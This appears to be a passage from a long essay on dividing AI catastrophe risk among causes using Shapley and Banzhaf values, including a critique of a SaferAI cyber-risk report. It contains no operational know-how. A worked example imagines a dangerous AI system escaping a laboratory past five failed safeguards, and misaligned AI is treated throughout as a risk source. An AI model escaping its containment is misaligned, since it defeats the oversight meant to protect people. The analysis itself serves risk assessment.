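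φᵢ(pv + (1 − p)w) = pφᵢ(v) + (1 − p)φᵢ(w)

The left-hand side is the cause's share of the expected risk. The right-hand side is the average of its shares under the two models, weighted by credence. Hart (1990) interprets additivity this way in a footnote in *Advances in Value Theory*: if one of two equally probable games will be played, a player's value beforehand is the average of the player's values in the two games.

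Suppose an analyst thinks the three-cause example has an even chance of being right. In the rival model, misaligned systems and misuse have the same effects as in the example, but racing has none, so the total risk is only 6 per cent.

| Model | M | U | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing amplifies the other causes | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Racing has no effect | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean of the two | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 13 |

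The analyst could also average the two risk functions first, which gives, for example, 7 per cent for misaligned systems with racing and 13 per cent for all three causes. Shapley's rule gives the same shares of 6.5, 3.5 and 3 when applied to these averages. But the rule that scales removal effects down in proportion gives racing 3.5 points if the analyst averages the shares and about 4 if the analyst averages the risks, so two people with identical beliefs could publish different figures.

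Solo effects, removal effects and the Banzhaf value are also linear, so linearity doesn't favour the Shapley value over them. Linearity also requires the analyst to use the same credences for every set of causes. Someone who learns that developers are racing might become more confident in a model where dangerous AI is near, since that would explain the race. If the analyst lets this inference affect the rows of v that include racing, the weights differ between rows and the formula no longer applies. Defining v by intervention avoids the problem, because a race imposed from outside is no evidence of how near dangerous AI is.

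### Outcomes that overlap

An analyst can also add shares across different kinds of catastrophe if no two of them can happen together. Suppose misaligned systems create a 4 per cent risk that humanity loses control of AI and a billion people die. Misuse creates a 2 per cent risk that a billion people die without any loss of control, so the two events cannot happen together.

| Outcome | M | U | Sum |
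|---|---|---|---|
| A billion deaths | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Both outcomes together | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| At least one outcome | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Adding the shares for deaths and for loss of control gives misaligned systems 8 and misuse 2, but the probability that at least one of these outcomes happens is 6 per cent, not 10. The sum counts the misaligned systems' single event twice, so they look four times as important as misuse when they are only twice as important. Subtracting the shares of the probability that both outcomes happen corrects the error, as does dividing the outcomes into deaths alone, loss of control alone, and both.

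The figures of 8 and 2 divide the expected number of outcomes, which is 0.10. Expected values add whether or not the outcomes overlap, so an analyst who measures expected deaths or dollars can add shares across overlapping catastrophes, as long as the total loss is the sum of the losses from each one.

Bienvenu and colleagues rejected additivity for yes-or-no queries because two functions with values 0 and 1 can sum to 2. Averaging over models avoids this objection because a weighted mean of probabilities is always a probability.

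### Why percentages don't average in the same way

Readers often see shares as percentages of the total risk, and linearity does not carry over to these percentages. Suppose the total risk is 2 per cent in model X and 40 per cent in model Y, with no baseline risk in either. Suppose also that the main cause is A in one model and B in the other.

| | A | B | Total | A as a percentage | B as a percentage |
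|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 90 | 10 |
| Model Y | 4 | 36 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Expected shares at equal credence | 2.9 | 18.1 | 21 | 14 | 86 |
| Mean of the percentages | | | | 50 | 50 |

Averaging the percentages gives A and B equal shares, although B accounts for about six times as much of the expected risk. To get the right percentages by averaging, one must weight each model by its credence multiplied by its total risk, which gives model Y a weight of 40/42, or about 95 per cent. That is also the credence the analyst should have in Y after learning that a catastrophe has occurred, because a catastrophe is twenty times as likely under Y as under the other model.

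A model with a high total can dominate the expected shares even when the analyst gives it little credence. With 95 per cent credence in X and 5 per cent in Y, B's expected share is still slightly larger than A's, at 1.99 against 1.91. Averaging the percentages would assign 86 per cent to A. When estimates of the total differ by orders of magnitude, percentages can therefore hide most of what matters about the disagreement.

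The mean percentage is the proportion of the risk that the analyst expects the correct model to assign to A. A government that wants to reduce the expected risk needs the shares in percentage points, or the percentages together with each model's total. An analyst who worries that a single alarming model, such as Y, will decide where the money goes should lower the credence in Y if its evidence is weak. Averaging percentages would instead give Y less weight because it predicts a high risk, regardless of its evidence.

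### Probability and log scales

The shares also depend on the scale on which the analyst measures risk. Suppose the baseline risk is 1 per cent, cause A doubles it, and cause B multiplies it by five. The risk is then 2 per cent with A, 5 per cent with B, and 10 per cent with both.

On the probability scale, A adds 1 point if it comes first and 5 if it comes after B, so its share is 3. B adds 4 or 8, so its share is 6. These are 33 and 67 per cent of the 9-point rise. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps represent equal multiplications, so A adds log 2 and B adds log 5 in either order. In base 10, these are 0.30 and 0.70, which sum to 1, so the shares are 30 and 70 per cent.

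The difference grows with the size of the multipliers. If A multiplies a risk of one in a million by ten and B multiplies it by a thousand, their shares are 45 and 55 per cent on the probability scale, but 25 and 75 per cent on the log scale. The shares are closer to equal on the probability scale because most of the rise in probability is a joint term, which Shapley's rule splits equally.

With three causes, even their ranking can depend on the scale. Suppose A doubles the risk in every combination, C multiplies it by ten, and B multiplies it by 2.2 when C is present and does nothing otherwise. With a baseline risk of 1 per cent, B gets 10 percentage points of the rise and A gets 9.5. On the log scale, A gets 18 per cent of the rise and B gets only 10 per cent. The ranking changes because B acts only when C has already raised the risk, and multiplying a higher risk by the same factor adds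 more percentage points.

Both calculations satisfy Shapley's axioms, because each scale defines its own function on sets. But additivity means something different on each scale. Adding the logarithms of risks is equivalent to multiplying the risks, so averaging log shares over rival models gives shares of the log of the geometric mean. If two equally credible models give total risks of 2 and 40 per cent, the geometric mean is 8.9 per cent, but the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 21 per cent.

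A log scale suits someone who wants to know by what factor each cause multiplies the risk. It is less suited to deciding which risk to spend money on, because it treats a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand the same as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent. Machine-learning researchers often face the same choice of scale. Sarpong and Commey discuss dividing a classifier's logit, the raw score from which it calculates a probability, and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

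A log scale cannot be used if v(S) can be zero, because zero has no logarithm. In the three-cause example, the risk is zero when none of the listed causes is present and when racing is the only one present. An analyst could replace those zeros with a small number, but the shares would then depend on the number chosen. Racing gets 13 per cent of the rise in log risk if the replacement is 0.1 per cent, and 7 per cent if it is 0.001 per cent. On the probability scale, it gets 30 per cent of the rise.

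### SaferAI's nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, applies the Shapley value on a log scale. Malcolm Murray and nineteen colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks. In each, the total risk is the expected economic damage per year, which is the product of four factors:

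- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts per attacker per year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack.

They compared a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help with two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" means AI as of October 2025, when they ran the last simulations. This level corresponds to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 55 per cent on Cybench (a set of hacking exercises) and OpenAI's Codex CLI scoring 12.5 per cent on BountyBench (a set of real software vulnerabilities). "Saturated" means an AI system that can complete the hardest tasks from both benchmarks that the models include.

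The table lists the nine models. The attackers' level runs from 1 for hobbyists to 5 for the most capable states.

| Attack | Level | Total risk with AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and business email fraud | 1 | rises, more than in any other model |
| Data theft with purchased credentials | 2 | rises |
| Phishing with information-stealing malware | 2 | rises |
| Denial of service | 3 | rises |
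| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | rises |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | falls |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | rises |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | rises |
| Espionage | 5 | falls |

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for ransomware against small firms. To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. In the ransomware model, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the human experts are closer to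 the truth, the attributions probably give too little weight to the number of attackers and the damage per attack, compared with the probability of success.

To attribute the change in risk, Murray and colleagues replace each factor's baseline mean, B, with its mean under AI, U. They take the logarithm of the product because Shapley shares add, while the models multiply their factors. They also say that using the logarithm makes the calculation easy and avoids giving necessary factors too little credit because part of it goes to other factors.

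In log space, changing factor j always adds log(U/B) for that factor, whatever values the other factors have. All the joint terms are therefore zero, and the solo effect, removal effect, Shapley value and Banzhaf value are the same. Unequal weights or a fixed order would also give the same shares, because the choice of a log scale for a product already determines them. The shares therefore don't depend on efficiency or equal credit for equal contributions, the properties that the report mentions as making the Shapley value ideal for the task.

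On the log scale, a factor's share shows how much the total risk would fall if that factor returned to its baseline. If AI multiplies the number of attackers by four, for example, returning that number to its baseline would divide the risk by four. The Shapley share on the dollar scale would not show how much the damage would fall. However, the log scale has this advantage only if the factors are separate. The report notes that a higher success rate might attract more attackers, in which case returning the success rate to its baseline would also reduce the number of attackers.

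The formula also multiplies the means of the factors, and the result can differ from the mean of their product. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves two factors unchanged and another thinks it triples both. The mean increase in total risk is fivefold, but the product of the mean increases is fourfold. The simulations draw all the factors from one expert at a time, so this gap can arise when some experts are consistently more pessimistic than others.

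### What the division by absolute values changes

Murray and colleagues next divide each log share by the sum of the absolute values of all four shares, so that readers can compare models with different totals. The absolute values of the resulting percentages always add up to 100, but the percentages themselves add up to less if some factors raise the risk and others lower it.

In an invented model, AI multiplies the four factors by 4, 2, 2 and ½, so total risk rises eightfold. In base 2, the log shares are 2, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 3, the logarithm of 8. Dividing each share by the sum of the absolute values, 5, gives percentages of 40, 20, 20 and −20. These add up to 60 rather than 100, which violates efficiency. Taking 40 per cent of the total of 3 would give the first factor 1.2, although its log share is 2.

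Dividing by the total of 3 instead would give percentages that add up to 100, but it would fail if the increases and decreases cancelled, because the total would then be zero. It would also give misleading signs when the total risk falls. In the espionage model, the shares of all four factors are negative with AI of late 2025, and dividing them by a negative total would make them look like increases.

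The percentages violate additivity too. Suppose a more capable system raises the log shares in the invented model to 3, 2, 2 and 1. Subtracting the earlier log shares shows that the improvement in AI added 1, 1, 1 and 2. The new percentages are 37.5, 25, 25 and 12.5, so the first factor's percentage has fallen even though AI now increases that factor more. Dividing by any total that changes causes this problem, but negative factors make it harder to recover the log shares from the percentages.

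None of the four factors clearly drives total risk across the nine models. The same factor can be crucial in one model and insignificant or even negative in another, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The factors may still contribute unevenly within each model. The report also finds fewer extreme percentages at the saturated level, but this does not necessarily mean that any factor has a smaller effect there.

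Some negative percentages may come from how the simulated experts made their estimates. They sometimes expected AI tools to hinder attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the mean when the baseline was highly skewed. Dividing by absolute values counts such a decrease towards the 100 per cent just like a well-supported increase.

Murray and colleagues repeat the attribution for the steps of an attack, using the standard catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. Five steps have more influence than the others: gaining initial access, running malicious code, obtaining higher privileges, moving through the network and causing the final damage. Again the pattern is not consistent across models. Initial access is among the most important steps in many models, but its attribution is negative in others. They describe their results as illustrative and advise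 against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Averaging the percentages over the nine models also doesn't explain the rise in total cyber damage. Suppose AI raises one kind of attack's damage from $1 million to $4 million by increasing the number of attackers, and another's from $1 billion to $2 billion by making each attack more destructive. Each factor's average share is 50 per cent, but the number of attackers accounts for only 0.3 per cent of the extra damage. Shapley shares in dollars would add up correctly across the models.

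### Reaching the same shares without additivity

Young (1985) showed that efficiency, symmetry and marginality (a cause's share depends only on its own marginal contributions) determine the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Someone who rejects additivity because it concerns sums of risk functions, when there is only one world to explain, therefore still arrives at the Shapley value if they accept these three axioms. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, Young's 1982 working paper, had the same aim. Hart calls it surprising that the three axioms imply additivity.

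The three-cause example shows how the proof works. Its joint terms are 4 for M, 2 for U, 6 for M with R, 2 for U with R, and 6 for all three. Terms that do not include M do not affect M's marginal contributions, so by marginality, we can remove them without changing M's share. This leaves a smaller risk function with terms of 4 for M, 6 for M with R, and 6 for all three, which total 16.

In this smaller function, misuse affects only the last term. Its share must therefore be the same as if that term were the whole risk, and symmetry and efficiency make that share 2. Racing affects only the last two terms, so its share must be the same as if they were the whole risk, which would then be 12. Misuse would still get 2, and misaligned systems and racing would be interchangeable, so each would get 5. Of the actual total of 16, misuse gets 2 and racing gets 5, which leaves 9 for misaligned systems.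 This is their Shapley value, and we reached it without adding shares from two risk functions.

Every function in this argument could describe a real risk, unlike some of those in the standard proof. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) gives a new proof of the theorem and shows that it also holds on several well-known restricted classes of games.

Rejecting additivity while keeping efficiency and symmetry therefore means giving up marginality. Oddly, a factor's share can then change even when the amounts it adds to the risk do not. In the earlier example, the hazard H alone brings a risk of 4 per cent, the amplifier F alone brings none, and both together bring 10 per cent. The rule that scales removal effects gives H 6.25 points. If F becomes dangerous by itself, so that it brings 10 per cent alone and 20 per cent with H, H's share under this rule rises to 7.69 points,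 although H still adds 4 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is 7 points in both cases.

Hart notes that Young used a stronger condition than marginality, namely that a player's share must not fall if none of the player's marginal contributions falls. For risk, this means that a safety measure can't increase a cause's share if it raises none of that cause's marginal contributions. Anyone tracking shares from year to year would want this property, but percentages lack it. A cause's percentage can rise merely because another cause has become less dangerous.

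*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) gives a more direct answer to the objection that there is only one risk function. It shows that the axioms need to hold only for the game under study, its subgames, and their sums and differences. A subgame includes only some of the causes. In the example, M and U without R form a subgame with a total of 6, and racing adds the remaining 14 points. Misaligned systems have a share of 4 in the subgame and 5 in the remainder, for a total of 9. Additivity here relates the risk with the race to the risk without it, and both come from the same v.

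Hart describes a derivation of the Shapley values, which he found with Mas-Colell, that assumes neither additivity nor symmetry. It assigns every set of causes a number, called its potential, which is zero for the empty set. Each cause's share is the drop in potential from removing that cause from the full set, and within every set the drops must add up to the set's risk. In the example, these conditions give a potential of 12 for all three causes, 3 without M, 7 without U and 6 without R. The shares of M, U and R are therefore 9, 5 and 6, which are their Shapley values. Someone who accepts these conditions needs no other axiom, though it's hard to say why shares of risk should be differences in a potential.

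The Shapley value can even be derived from axioms that include neither additivity nor efficiency. Casajus (2012), in *The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity*, replaces efficiency with the condition that, when the total stays the same, one player can gain only at another's expense. These results do not show that additivity is correct, but they make it harder to reject the Shapley value by objecting to additivity alone.

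### Additivity as an attitude to risk

Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, gives additivity a different interpretation. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents a person's preferences by numbers, so that the utility of a lottery is the mean of its prizes' utilities. Roth proves that the Shapley value is such a utility for someone comparing positions in different games if and only if that person is neutral to two kinds of risk. In *The expected utility of playing a game* (1988), he recalls that the question arose in his teaching, when he could not explain which comparisons the Shapley value made meaningful.

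*The Degree Measure as Utility Function over Positions in Networks* (van den Brink and Rusinowska, 2017) distinguishes ordinary risk, which comes from lotteries, from strategic risk, which comes from the interaction of the players. A person neutral to ordinary risk is indifferent between a position in the average of two games and a lottery over that position in the original games. *The Shapley group value* (2014) gives Roth's condition for neutrality to strategic risk. If a prize requires all s players, a position in the game must be worth the same as 1/s of the prize obtained alone.

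*Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (Ertemel, 2026) derives linearity from neutrality to ordinary risk. The paper also notes that expected utility theory alone does not imply this neutrality, because it does not specify the value of the averaged game. A person can therefore satisfy expected utility theory and still reject additivity.

Nobody chooses to take racing's position in a catastrophe, but an insurer could be required to pay racing's share of the damage. Suppose that share is either $6 billion or nothing, depending on which of two equally credible models is right. Additivity implies a value of $3 billion for this liability, but the insurer might set a higher figure because a $6 billion loss could bankrupt it. That is a coherent reason to reject additivity for shares measured in money.

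The reason is weaker when v is the probability of one catastrophe of fixed severity. A government that gives equal odds to a risk of 20 per cent and a risk of 6 per cent faces an overall probability of 13 per cent. If it cares only about avoiding the catastrophe, it has no reason to prefer a known risk of 13 per cent, unless it treats uncertainty about models differently from ordinary chance. An insurer could also recover additivity by letting v measure expected disutility (how bad the losses would be for it) instead of dollars. Its shares would then add across models, but they would be on a different scale and might rank the causes differently.

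Neutrality to strategic risk, a separate matter, means treating racing's part in the 6-point joint term of all three causes as equivalent to a one-third chance of producing those 6 points alone. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* reports Roth's warning that the value is insufficient for decisions by players who are not neutral to strategic risk, and proposes measuring the uncertainty by the variance of the payoffs. Across the six orders of entry in the example, racing's contribution has a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 6, which would be zero if the causes did not interact.

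Someone who rejects only strategic neutrality can keep additivity. Ertemel keeps neutrality to ordinary risk and lets the members of a joint term have unequal chances of receiving it. If those chances stay in the same proportions when some members leave, the result is the family of weighted Shapley values. For example, if three members have chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two must divide a joint term 3 to 2 when only they take part. Van den Brink and Rusinowska report Roth's further result that the Banzhaf value represents someone who is neutral to ordinary risk but averse to strategic risk.

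## What would the Banzhaf value give instead?

Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value averages a cause's marginal contributions, but it gives the same weight to every set of other causes. In the three-cause example, it assigns 8.5 percentage points to misaligned systems, 4.5 to misuse and 5.5 to racing. These figures add up to 18.5, not the total risk of 20, because the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency.

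The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting. Wang and Jia (2022) report in *Data Banzhaf* that Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946, and that John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964 and James Coleman in 1971. Banzhaf argued that weighted voting doesn't work. For example, suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a law needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass it, so the party with 2 seats has as much power as each of the others. Banzhaf's measure counts a voter's swings, which are the sets of other voters that lose without that voter but win if that voter joins. For each party, two of the four possible sets of other parties are swings, so each party has a value of 1/2.

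*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) compares this count with the Shapley–Shubik index, the Shapley value applied to voting. That index counts the orders in which a voter's arrival turns a losing set into a winning one. The two measures are related, but Dubey and Shapley stress that they are not equivalent.

For a risk function with n causes, the Banzhaf value of cause i is

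βᵢ(v) = ( 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ) · Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets S that do not contain i. With three causes, each cause has four marginal contributions, and its Banzhaf value is their unweighted average.

| Cause | Joins no other | Joins M | Joins U | Joins R | Joins both others | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | – | 4 | 10 | 16 | 8.5 | 9 |
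| U | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |
| R | 0 | 6 | 2 | – | 14 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Sum | | | | | | 18.5 | 20 |

One can also calculate the Banzhaf value without computing marginal contributions, by subtracting the average risk without the cause from the average risk with it. The four sets that include racing have an average risk of 8.5 per cent and the four that don't have an average of 3 per cent, so racing's Banzhaf value is 5.5 percentage points.

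Wang and Jia mention that the Banzhaf values give the best least-squares additive approximation to a function on sets, which helps to explain the missing 1.5 points. In the example, the approximation starts at −3.5 per cent with no causes and adds 8.5, 4.5 and 5.5 points for the causes that are present, so it reaches 15 per cent with all three. The Banzhaf values sum to 18.5, the rise from −3.5 to 15. The approximation differs from the actual risk with no causes and with all three because it also has to fit the six sets in between.

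### A different average, not a different constant

The Banzhaf values of 8.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are 94, 90 and 92 per cent of the Shapley values of 9, 5 and 6, so no single constant converts one set into the other. This contradicts Sempere's 2020 post on Shapley values, which describes the Banzhaf power index as the Shapley value with a different normalizing constant, limited to yes-or-no outcomes.

The claim is false even for yes-or-no outcomes. In the earlier case of the polluted pond, the salmon die only if the first firm and at least one of the other two pollute. For each firm, there are four combinations of the other two polluting or not. The first firm's choice determines whether the salmon die in three of them, and each of the other firms' choices does so in one. Their Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, while their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The first firm's Banzhaf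 value is three times that of each other firm, but its Shapley value is four times theirs.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values weight the sets that a cause can join differently. With three causes, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to each set containing one of the other causes, and 1/3 to the set containing both, while the Banzhaf value gives each set 1/4. The gap widens as the number of causes grows, because most sets are of medium size. With ten causes, sets that contain three to six of the other nine get 82 per cent of the weight under the Banzhaf value and 40 per cent under the Shapley value. Sets that contain at least eight of the other nine get 2 per cent under the Banzhaf value and 20 per cent under the Shapley value.

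### What replaces efficiency

If we drop efficiency, the remaining three axioms permit a rule that gives every cause a share of zero. Sets of axioms for the Banzhaf value therefore usually replace the null player axiom with the stronger dummy player axiom. A dummy player is a cause that adds the same amount to the risk in every combination, and the axiom requires its share to equal that amount. Solo effects, removal effects and the Shapley value also satisfy this axiom, so a further axiom is needed to single out the Banzhaf value.

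Dubey and Shapley's own replacement for efficiency requires the voters' scores, before division by 2ⁿ⁻¹, to add up to the total number of swings in the game. In the pond case that total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The condition does identify the measure, but it is hard to see why somebody who didn't already want to count swings would accept it.

A more persuasive condition is the merging property. If an analyst combines two causes into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent, its share must equal the sum of the two earlier shares. Ehud Lehrer showed in 1988 that a reduction axiom of this kind, together with three axioms that all semivalues satisfy, leads to the Banzhaf value. Andrzej Nowak derived the value without additivity in 1997, using the merging property with symmetry, the dummy player axiom and Young's marginality. Game theorists have since found that the merging property and the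 dummy player axiom are enough by themselves.

We can keep symmetry and additivity and look at the joint terms. By symmetry, each cause gets an equal share of the 6 points that arise only when all three are present. Merging misaligned systems with racing leaves a term for two causes, and merging the result with misuse leaves a term for one. By the dummy player axiom, that one cause must get 6, because it always adds 6 points. Since merging two causes preserves their combined share, each of the two must have had 3 before the second merger, and each of the three must have had 1.5 before the first.

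The Banzhaf value thus gives each of k causes 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of their joint term, where the Shapley value gives 1/k. The two fractions are equal for one or two causes, but beyond that the Banzhaf shares no longer add up to the whole term. Three causes together receive three-quarters of it, five receive 5/16, and ten receive about 2 per cent. In this setting, Roth's aversion to strategic risk means that a place in a joint term of three or more causes is worth less than an equal share of it.

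### Merging misaligned systems and racing

In the running example, merging M and R produces a risk function with two causes. The merged cause alone brings a 10 per cent risk, misuse alone brings 2 per cent, and both together bring 20 per cent.

| | M and R together | U | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, listed separately | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Shapley value, merged | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Banzhaf value, listed separately | 14 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
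| Banzhaf value, merged | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The Banzhaf value of the pair, misaligned systems and racing, stays at 14 because half the weight for each cause falls on sets that contain the other and half on sets that don't. When misuse is absent, misaligned systems add 4 points without racing and 10 with it, while racing adds 0 points without misaligned systems and 6 with them. Half the sum of these four numbers is 10, which is what the two causes add jointly. The same calculation gives 18 when misuse is present, and the average of 10 and 18 is 14.

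This property would be useful for lists of AI risks, which divide the same danger in different ways. Analysts would get the same total for organizational failure and racing whether they listed the two separately or merged them. Under the Shapley value, merging two causes can raise or lower their combined share. If three causes are all needed for a 10 per cent risk, merging two of them lowers their combined share from 6.7 points to 5. If any two of the three are enough, merging raises it from 6.7 to 10, since the merged cause can produce the whole risk without the third. So a developer that wanted a smaller share could in some cases get one just by persuading the analyst to count its activities differently.

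But the property doesn't prevent the merger from changing the values of the causes outside it. Misuse's Banzhaf value rises from 4.5 points to 6, although nothing about misuse has changed. Its Shapley value rises by less, from 5 to 6. Before the merger, misuse could join four sets, adding 2, 2, 4 and 10 points. The merger removes the two sets that separate misaligned systems from racing, so only the 2 and the 10 remain.

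The property also holds only when merging two causes at a time. Merging all three at once gives a single cause with a value of 20, while their separate values sum to 18.5. Sempere uses "irrelevance of cabals" for the requirement that a group's value should not depend on whether it acts as one agent, and says the Banzhaf power index meets it because the index deals only with yes-or-no outcomes. But the property holds for a pair of causes in any risk function, whatever the kind of outcome, and a cabal of three can still gain or lose by merging.

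### A family of averages

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) asked which rules remain if one drops efficiency and keeps the other axioms. They accepted efficiency as a natural requirement when dividing a total fairly. But other researchers wanted to measure the prospects of playing a given role in a game, and for that purpose they saw no need for the prospects to sum to a fixed total.

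They define a semivalue by four conditions. It must be linear, it must be symmetric, it must give no negative shares if no cause ever lowers the risk, and it must give each cause exactly the risk it adds if the causes never interact. They prove that every semivalue can be calculated in the same way. A cause's share is the average risk it adds when each other cause is present independently with probability p, averaged again over some probability distribution of p. Each distribution gives a different semivalue.

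In the running example, the expected contributions are

M: 4 + 6p + 6p²

U: 2 + 2p + 6p²

R: 8p + 6p²

Racing has no solo effect, so its formula has no constant. It belongs to two pairs, with joint terms of 6 and 2 points. Each counts only if the other member of the pair is present, so together they contribute 8p. The trio's joint term of 6 points counts only if both other causes are present, so it contributes 6p².

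| Rule | M | U | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (solo effects) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| p = 1/3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| p = 1/2 (Banzhaf value) | 8.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| p uniform between 0 and 1 (Shapley value) | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| p = 0.9 | 14.3 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 35.0 |
| p = 1 (removal effects) | 16 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

The Banzhaf value sets p at one half, which makes all sets of other causes equally likely. The Shapley value treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This gives the average over orders because it is equivalent to each cause arriving at a random moment between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are equally likely, and when a cause arrives at moment p, each of the others is already present with probability p. As Dubey and colleagues note, the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency.

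Misuse ranks above racing when p is below 1/3, and racing ranks higher when p is above 1/3. Which of them is the bigger cause therefore depends on how many other dangers one assumes are present. Misaligned systems rank first for every value of p.

The theorem assumes that the list of causes can grow without limit and that the rule must be consistent across lists of different lengths. Adding the price of tea to the list, for example, must not change the other shares. For a fixed list, more rules would qualify. With exactly three causes, an analyst could count only the sets that contain exactly one other cause, which would give shares of 7, 3 and 4. No distribution of p produces these shares, because any distribution that gives some chance of including exactly one of the other two causes also gives some chance of including neither or both.

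### Does it reveal interaction?

With two causes, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, so it gives no more information about interaction. With three, it gives somewhat more. Suppose three interchangeable causes together create a 10 per cent risk.

| Model | Expected contribution | Solo effect | Removal effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 10p² | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
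| Any two suffice | 20p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Any one suffices | 10(1 − p)² | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Each adds a third | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The Shapley value is the same in every row, as efficiency and symmetry require. The Banzhaf value distinguishes the model in which any two causes suffice, and the one in which the causes don't interact, from the others. But it gives 2.5 both when all three causes are needed and when any one is enough. These two models are the most important to tell apart, since their removal effects are 10 and 0. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value can't separate them because it gives the same result for a risk function and its dual. The same is true of any semivalue that treats p and 1 − p alike.

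If the Banzhaf values don't sum to the total risk, at least three causes interact. With three causes, the sum falls short of the total by a quarter of the joint term of all three. In the running example, this is a quarter of 6, or 1.5 points. Where any two causes suffice, the joint term of all three is −20, so the values sum to 15, which is 5 points more than the total. A sum that equals the total doesn't rule out interaction, because interactions between two causes don't change the sum, however strong they are, and with more than three causes, positive and negative terms can cancel.

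### One cause against five

The choice between the two rules can also change which cause ranks highest. For example, a laboratory might have a dangerous AI system and five safeguards, any one of which would stop the system from escaping. If all five failed, the risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent. A separate cause, such as a hostile state stealing the system, adds 3 percentage points whatever else happens, so the total risk is 23 per cent.

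| | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each safeguard failure | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Sum | 23 | 9.25 | 103 |

Shapley's rule divides the 20 points by five, so each failure gets 4 points and ranks above theft, which gets 3. Banzhaf's rule divides them by 2⁴, or 16, so each failure gets 1.25 points and ranks below theft. If all five safeguards have in fact failed and the laboratory can fix only one problem, following the Banzhaf ranking would lead it to prevent theft, which lowers the risk by 3 points, when repairing any one safeguard would lower it by 20.

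The Shapley value ranks the causes correctly here, but it can produce the same error in other cases. With seven safeguards, it would assign 2.9 points to each failure and rank theft first. The Banzhaf value of each failure would fall to 0.3, while the removal effect would still be 20. Both rules assign less to a cause that depends on other causes, even when those other causes are already present.

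A failure contributes 20p⁴ on average, so the ranking changes once p is above 0.62, when this contribution exceeds 3. Someone who thinks each of the other safeguards is more likely than not to hold may reasonably worry about theft first, but if they know that four have failed, they should repair the fifth.

### Which worlds should count?

Neither rule is designed for a world in which most of the causes are already present. If each of the other causes in the running example is present with a probability of 90 per cent, racing contributes 12.1 points on average. Its Shapley value is 6 and its Banzhaf value is 5.5, both about half that average. The Shapley value is slightly closer because the causes reinforce one another and it gives more weight to the full set. The Banzhaf value is closer when any one of three causes is enough. At the same probability, an added cause then contributes only 0.1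 points on average, compared with a Banzhaf value of 2.5 and a Shapley value of 3.3.

Both the Banzhaf and Shapley values can be defended as the natural choice for an analyst who knows nothing about which causes will be present. Banzhaf's equal weights for all sets correspond to a separate toss of a fair coin for each cause, so finding one other cause present leaves the probability of the next at one half. Shapley's weights correspond to coins that share an unknown bias, and the same finding raises that probability to two-thirds.

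For catastrophic risk, the second assumption seems more plausible. A world careless enough to race is probably also careless about misuse and about testing its systems. This is a modest argument for Shapley's weights over Banzhaf's, and it doesn't depend on the efficiency axiom. But if the analyst has evidence about which causes are present, the argument doesn't justify spreading p evenly from 0 to 1. It would then be better to use an estimated probability for each cause, as engineers do when they rank the components of a plant.

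### Scaling up to the total

Analysts who want to use the Banzhaf value but need shares that add up to the total risk can multiply all the values by the same factor. In the running example, the factor is 20/18.5, and the rescaled shares are 9.2 for misaligned systems, 4.9 for misuse and 5.9 for racing. Rescaling looks harmless here because these shares are close to the Shapley values of 9, 5 and 6.

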